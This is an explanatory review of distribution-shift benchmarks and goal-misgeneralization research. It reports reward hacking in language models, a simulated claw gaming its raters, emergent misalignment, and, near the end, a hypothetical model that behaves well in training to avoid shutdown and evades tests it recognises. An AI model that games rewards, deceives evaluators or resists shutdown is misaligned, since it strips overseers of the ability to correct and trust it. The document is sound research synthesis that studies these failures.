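| Complete program code | Code repository | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4% | 67.9% | No |

The toxic comments dataset is the only one with a pure subpopulation shift. The other nine involve domains that are new to the model. The models date from around 2020 and many are small by current standards, so the table is a poor guide to how large pretrained models would do on the same tasks.

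### Comparing like with like

A model's score on the wheat data depends partly on how difficult the test fields are. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. A model trained in Europe might score badly on North American fields only because those fields are difficult, and a model trained in North America might do no better.

To measure the effect of the shift itself, Koh and colleagues trained one model on the usual domains and another on the same number of images from a mixture that included some of the new domains. They tested both on the same remaining images. The model trained on the mixture scored 63.3% and the other scored 49.6%, so the shift lowered the score by about 14 points.

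The benchmark uses this comparison for four of the ten datasets. Koh and colleagues did not use it for the comments and reviews because many groups were too small to supply enough training examples. They considered it unnecessary for the cameras and code repositories because they had randomly assigned many domains to training or testing, so the new domains should be about as hard as the old ones. For the molecules, they followed earlier work and compared with a random split.

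The drop in accuracy on tumours, from 93.2% to 70.3%, is between scores on slides from different hospitals. In another experiment, the researchers moved one of the new hospital's ten slides into the training data and tested on the other nine. Accuracy was 82.9% with that slide in the training data and 71.0% without it. Measured on the same nine slides, the gap is therefore 12 points instead of 23, but this is probably an underestimate because one slide is a small sample of a hospital's work.

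The choice of hospital matters as well. Koh and colleagues picked the test hospital because its slides looked the most distinctive. At another hospital that was also absent from the training data, the model scored 84.9%, although that figure is somewhat flattering because they used this hospital to decide when to stop training. Even at the test hospital, accuracy varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. (These are the slides on which Miller and colleagues found that in-distribution accuracy predicted little.)

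Shifts can also compound one another. On satellite images from before 2013, the land-use model was 69.1% accurate in Africa, better than in Asia, Europe or the Americas. On images from 2016 onwards, its accuracy in Africa fell to 32.3%, while it stayed at or above 55% in every other region. Breaking down the old test scores by region would not have revealed this weakness, because it only appeared when the years changed too.

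### Methods designed for shift

If a model can see which domain each training example comes from, it might learn to rely on what the domains have in common. Koh and colleagues tried three methods based on this kind of information:

- CORAL penalises a network if the features it computes have different averages or correlations in different domains.
- Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, looks for features on which the same simple classifier works best in every domain.
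- Group DRO gives the most weight in training to the domain where the model is doing worst.

Ordinary training, which minimises the average error, did as well or better in almost every case. On the tumour slides it scored 70.3%, compared with 59.5% for CORAL, 64.2% for IRM and 68.4% for Group DRO. When the researchers tuned CORAL and IRM, on several datasets they ended up choosing the weakest penalty they had tried, which was the closest setting to ordinary training.

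The exception was toxic comments, where Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. But little of that gain came from using information about groups. Toxic comments are a minority in the data, and ordinary training gives them little weight. When Koh and colleagues trained the model on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had already reached a similar conclusion using DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight alternatives, and found that ordinary training, carefully done, matched or beat the best earlier results. On PACS, which mixes photographs with drawings and paintings, it averaged 85.7% accuracy on unseen styles, against 84.5% for the best earlier method.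 Part of that advantage comes from a larger network and more varied training images, so the comparison with older papers doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mainly criticized how researchers choose settings, and argued that a method is incomplete until it includes a rule for choosing them. Someone who develops a method for unknown conditions has no data from those conditions to tune it on. Some researchers didn't explain in their papers how they chose their settings, so they may have used the test data.

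Methods that target a specific change can help where general methods fail, but they require someone to know what will change. For example, hospitals stain their tissue slides differently, and earlier work had closed the accuracy gap on a version of the tumour data by varying the colours of the training images.

### How common are large drops?

WILDS can't answer this question, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets on which performance fell substantially. They also describe several real shifts that they left out because the effect was small or had another cause:

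- A model that lists the objects in driving scenes scored 87.1% on a mixture of day and night images and 89.7% on images without daylight. After training in New York, it scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California.
- Models that predict star ratings from reviews lost at most 1.1 points on later years of Amazon reviews and 3.1 points on later years of Yelp reviews, compared with models trained on those years.
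- A model that predicted whether people stopped by the New York police had weapons was much less precise for Black pedestrians. Training only on stops of Black pedestrians didn't help, so Koh and colleagues attribute the disparity to noisier data, possibly a result of biased policing.

The driving result depends on the task. Other researchers found that models did worse on night images from the same collection when they had to draw a box around each object, which is harder than identifying whether a car is present. WILDS therefore shows that large drops occur in a wide range of applications, but a developer can't use it to estimate how likely a large drop is in a new application.

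### When does a drop reveal a shortcut?

The controlled comparisons rule out the explanation that the new data are simply harder, but they don't show that the model used a shortcut. In the satellite data, for example, the mix of buildings in Africa has fewer recreational facilities and more single homes than the mix elsewhere, and this alone could lower accuracy.

The evidence for a shortcut is stronger in the toxicity data. About 32% of the test comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with 9% of those that mention Christians, and the training data have similar proportions. A model could therefore treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. A model trained with one version of Group DRO correctly classified 92.6% of non-toxic comments that mention Christians but only 72.2% of those that mention Black people. On toxic comments, it was more accurate for those that mention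 Black people (79.6%) than for those that mention Christians (69.2%). A model that is more likely to predict "toxic" when a comment mentions Black people would produce this pattern, although differences in how reliably people labelled the comments may also contribute.

A shortcut can also go unnoticed on new data, as on the benchmarks that Salaudeen and Koyejo call misspecified. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this with models that answer a question by picking out a phrase from a passage, all trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset for this task. Earlier work had documented five shortcuts in such models, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and measured how much lower the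 models' accuracy was on the second group.

They then checked whether the models that did best on other datasets also relied least on shortcuts. The table gives the rank correlation between the two rankings.

| Dataset used to rank the models | Correlation with low shortcut reliance |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
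| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Two of the five out-of-distribution datasets were much worse guides than the ordinary test. SQuAD may have had an advantage because its accuracy scores and the shortcut measurements come from the same questions, but this can't explain why the other datasets differ so much from one another.

One explanation is that the datasets share shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained new models on SearchQA, accuracy dropped by 16% on average where the shortcuts failed, compared with 3% for a model trained on SQuAD. A model could therefore do well on SearchQA by using those shortcuts. However, TriviaQA was the best dataset for exposing shortcuts, even though training on it produced a drop of 15%. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions also distorts the rankings. They studied one task and five known shortcuts, so the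 correlations may differ for other tasks or shortcuts. Their measure of shortcut reliance needed only ordinary validation questions and a specific shortcut to look for, not out-of-distribution data.

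## Experiments in which agents pursue the wrong goal

When a shortcut misleads an image classifier, the harm depends on what people do with the wrong answer, but an agent takes many actions in a row, and a wrong cue can misdirect all of them. Researchers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the agent's behaviour and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If another goal earns the same reward as the intended one during training, the agent may learn that goal and pursue it competently even when the two goals require different behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, liken this failure, called goal misgeneralization, to shortcut learning, with a reward function as the shortcut.

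A competent agent with a wrong goal can do more harm than one that fails to function. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested an agent whose task was to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. In training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. Capability failures like this usually led to few or no penalties in that game. When the researchers instead used a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it, incurred repeated penalties and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent received its past rewards as input, so it had the information it needed to detect the mistake.

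### How the idea reached alignment research

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) presented the first experiments designed to show agents pursuing the wrong goal. The paper cites Geirhos and colleagues to explain why an agent might learn a proxy, a goal that coincides with the intended one in training. The proxy may depend on simpler features or on features that the network's inductive bias favours. It may also come up more often than the intended goal, which makes it easier to learn.

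The research on benchmarks had less influence. Langosco and colleagues cite Recht and colleagues only in passing, as evidence that deep networks are sensitive to distribution shift, and do not cite WILDS. Shah and colleagues cite D'Amour and colleagues on underspecification, but not Recht and colleagues, WILDS, or Geirhos and colleagues.

Amodei and colleagues had already discussed distribution shift as a safety problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Langosco and colleagues credit *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) as perhaps among the first papers to separate failures of goals from failures of capability. That paper focused on models that learn to search internally for ways to achieve an objective. Goal misgeneralization doesn't require such a search, and none of the experiments below depends on one.

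### Coins, cheese and keys

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels with varied layouts, but the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

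This behaviour fits at least two proxies, "move right" and "go to the wall". To tell them apart, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. The system also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible, so the critic had learned a different proxy from the component that chose the agent's actions.

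Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each level. Their agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

A small amount of variety in training was less effective in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within an area near the corner, and the agents continued to rely on location until the area was quite large.

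In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the line blocked the way to the gem). Whether favouring colour over shape was a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, because the training reward fitted both goals equally well.

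*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the opposite preference in agents trained to reach objects of particular colours and shapes. Across 108 agents, shape generally influenced later choices more than colour. Some agents also learned a second goal after the first, and features of the first goal continued to attract them even when the second goal lacked those features. A designer therefore can't assume that a preference found in one maze will hold in another, or that later training replaces what an agent learned earlier.

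A proxy can also be a useful step towards the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests, each of which used up one key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. It occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

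### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ through an environment. One treats the agent as pursuing some goal, and averages over the possible reward functions R:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

Here p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing goal R takes path τ, and η(R) is the prior probability of that goal. The other explanation, p_dev(τ), averages over fixed rules that turn observations into actions without any goal. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low but p_agt is higher on average than p_dev.

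The researchers checked this on paths they had constructed in a small grid. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for paths to the goal's old location, and about 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. In CoinRun, they had to infer the agent's goal by watching it and changing the levels.

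The definition by Shah and colleagues covers any learning system. A model meets it if, in the new setting, it could do the intended task with a little tuning but instead behaves in a way that amounts to doing some other task well. The model needs no internal representation of a goal. The definition also covers the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals, whose "goal" would be to detect the hospital. For a classifier like that, the word "goal" adds little to "shortcut". It is more informative for an agent that has to find its way around obstacles to reach the wrong place.

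In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent earns points for apples, loses points when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained it on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it for 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields and got fewer apples as a result, although it had never been rewarded for collecting a shield. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

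Another example involves no reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" The examples were consistent both with asking only for the values needed and with always asking a question before answering.

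### When the feedback itself is wrong

Specification gaming is a different failure, in which the feedback rewards behaviour that the designers don't want. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simulated claw trained with human ratings to grasp a ball. It learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, and the raters rewarded this because it looked like grasping. The claw scored well on its reward, and better ratings would have helped. The CoinRun agent's reward was already correct, and the agent scored badly on it once the coin had moved.

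The two failures can be hard to tell apart without training records. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human ratings, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had seen few harmful questions in training and had learned to be informative whatever the question. But the raters were told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have rewarded such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault.

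### Language models trained on a misleading pattern

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) adapted the fixed-coin experiment to language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models from three families on them. The correct answer was always option A in one version of the training and varied in position in the other, and only correct answers were rewarded in both.

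On 135 new questions with shuffled options, Llama 3.1 8B was 82% accurate after the varied training. After the always-A training, it was 31% accurate and chose A 94% of the time. Many models could still solve the problems. One worked out that the answer was 2, which was option D, and then selected A. The table shows how often models reasoned correctly but chose a wrong option, according to an automatic check of the final number and a more lenient judgement by another language model.

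| Model | Number check: varied training | Number check: always A | Model judge: varied training | Model judge: always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |

The two measures differ widely for the 3B model, so the exact rates are uncertain. The training schedule may also have contributed to the split, because the models first learned to answer with just a letter and later to reason before answering. The larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut, but Llama 3.1 8B did not, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

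The habit sometimes spread to other questions. Qwen2.5 1.5B chose killing people for money over honest work in 84% of samples when killing was option A, and in none when it was option B, so it had learned to prefer a position, not violence. After 200 further training steps with varied answers, it still chose killing 70% of the time when that was option A. These results come from a single prompt, and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option.

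"Choose A" is a minimal goal, since it takes no planning. But the correct reasoning is good evidence that the models could still do the intended task, as the definition by Shah and colleagues requires.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built two policies into a small model, Gemma 3 1B. Under the first, called Alice, the model answers science questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labelled "Distribution: B". Under the second, Bob, it does the reverse. After learning from examples of both, the model followed each policy about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. The model came to follow Alice every time, so its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions differed only in their labels.

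Their mathematical model shows why. Suppose each policy i has weight w_i and average training reward r_i, and the weighted average reward is r̄. The weights are a softmax of adjustable scores, and gradient training changes policy i's score at the rate w_i(r_i − r̄). This formula includes only rewards on the training tasks, so behaviour elsewhere has no effect. By this account, if an intended policy and a proxy tie for the highest training reward, whichever starts with more weight will see its weight grow relative to the other's.

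Barzdukas and colleagues also labelled questions with years and trained the model on 2025 and then on 2026. Each round improved its answers for that year, but its accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero because all three policies they had planted refused those questions. These experiments show that such failures are possible, but not that ordinary training produces policies like these.

### Is emergent misalignment the same thing?

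Emergent misalignment is when a model behaves badly across many areas after training on a narrow task. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give manipulative advice on unrelated topics. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists it and goal misgeneralization as forms of unintended generalization.

Emergent misalignment is related to goal misgeneralization, but goal misgeneralization starts from correct feedback, whereas the training data for emergent misalignment are often harmful in themselves. In goal misgeneralization, the model also pursues another goal coherently, which may not happen in emergent misalignment. When Tagade and colleagues repeatedly asked the fine-tuned models who they were, most gave inconsistent and often false answers. The researchers conclude that the training destabilises a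 model's usual character instead of giving it a coherent new one. This is in dispute, since earlier work they cite found that a single "toxic persona" feature inside a model strongly controlled the effect.

### Training against the worst case

If varied training prevents agents from learning the wrong goal, an algorithm could search for the most useful training situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this idea in mazes where the true goal is to reach the cheese, but pursuing a proxy goal, such as going to the corner, usually leads there too.

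Suppose the intended goal and the proxy conflict in a fraction α of the training levels, and each level is scored from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 point in each of those levels and none in the others, so its average score is within α of the best possible. If α = 0.01, training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore produce an agent with the wrong goal.

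Minimax-regret training optimizes for the worst case instead of the average. Regret is the best achievable score in a level minus the agent's score. The agent trains on levels that an adversary chooses for their high regret. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can increase regret by moving the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the optimum on this criterion loses at most ε on average after deployment, for any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen.

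Real algorithms only approximate this ideal. In the cheese maze, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of levels distinguished it from the true one. All the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels did. The strongest method, which could edit levels and was given the best achievable score in each, still worked when such levels made up only 0.001% of the original distribution. But when it had to estimate the best score from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in a maze with keys and chests. If no training level distinguished the goals, the adversary could help only if it could create one by editing.

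Nobody has to name the proxy in advance, but the method needs a simulator that can produce situations that reveal it and a reward that is still correct in those situations. These are much stronger assumptions outside a maze.

### Does the argument extend to advanced AI?

"Move right" is just a description that happens to fit the agent's behaviour, so researchers may be reading such goals into what agents do. But the description correctly predicted what the agent would do at a permeable wall. Brown and Young tested the idea more widely. They gave every object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict choices between pairs they had held out. The predictions were right about 90% of the time, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent in situations that training had not covered. This supports using goals to forecast behaviour, but doesn't show that the agents represent goals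 or plan towards them.

Researchers built most of these environments to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues say so, and add that their examples show little about how likely the failure is in practice. The agent that followed its partner is a partial exception because other researchers had developed it for a different purpose, but someone still had to introduce the misleading partner.

The CoinRun result suggests that a little variety in training often fixes the problem, but designers must know what to vary. In CoinRun, they knew that the coin's position mattered. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the Covid-19 pandemic, that learns to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings where its user prefers. Before 2020, few designers would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data, and many other features of the world are just as constant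 during training.

Ngo and colleagues argue that a more capable system may understand what its designers meant without having that as its goal, because training selects for low error on the training tasks and for whatever the learning process favours. They give the example of an agent that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. If the second model is wrong, improving the first makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. This argument does not show that greater capability never corrects a goal. The larger Qwen models, for instance, were much less likely to use the option A shortcut.

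A safety test that resembles training can't establish whether an agent learned the intended goal, because an agent with a proxy goal can pass it, just as a model that relies on a shortcut can pass an i.i.d. test. If the proxy and intended goals conflict in one situation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 randomly drawn situations has about a 90% chance of including no conflicts. Testers therefore need to find situations in which the goals conflict, which is the same problem the designers face.

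Deliberately unusual tests could also fail if a system recognises them. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that has an undesired goal but behaves well in training to avoid being shut down by its developers. To expose it, testers would need a situation that it mistook for real use. Ngo and colleagues found that GPT-4 could tell with 100% accuracy whether news articles might have been in its training data. A model like the hypothetical one would need this ability, among others, but the result is not evidence that GPT-4 had a hidden goal.
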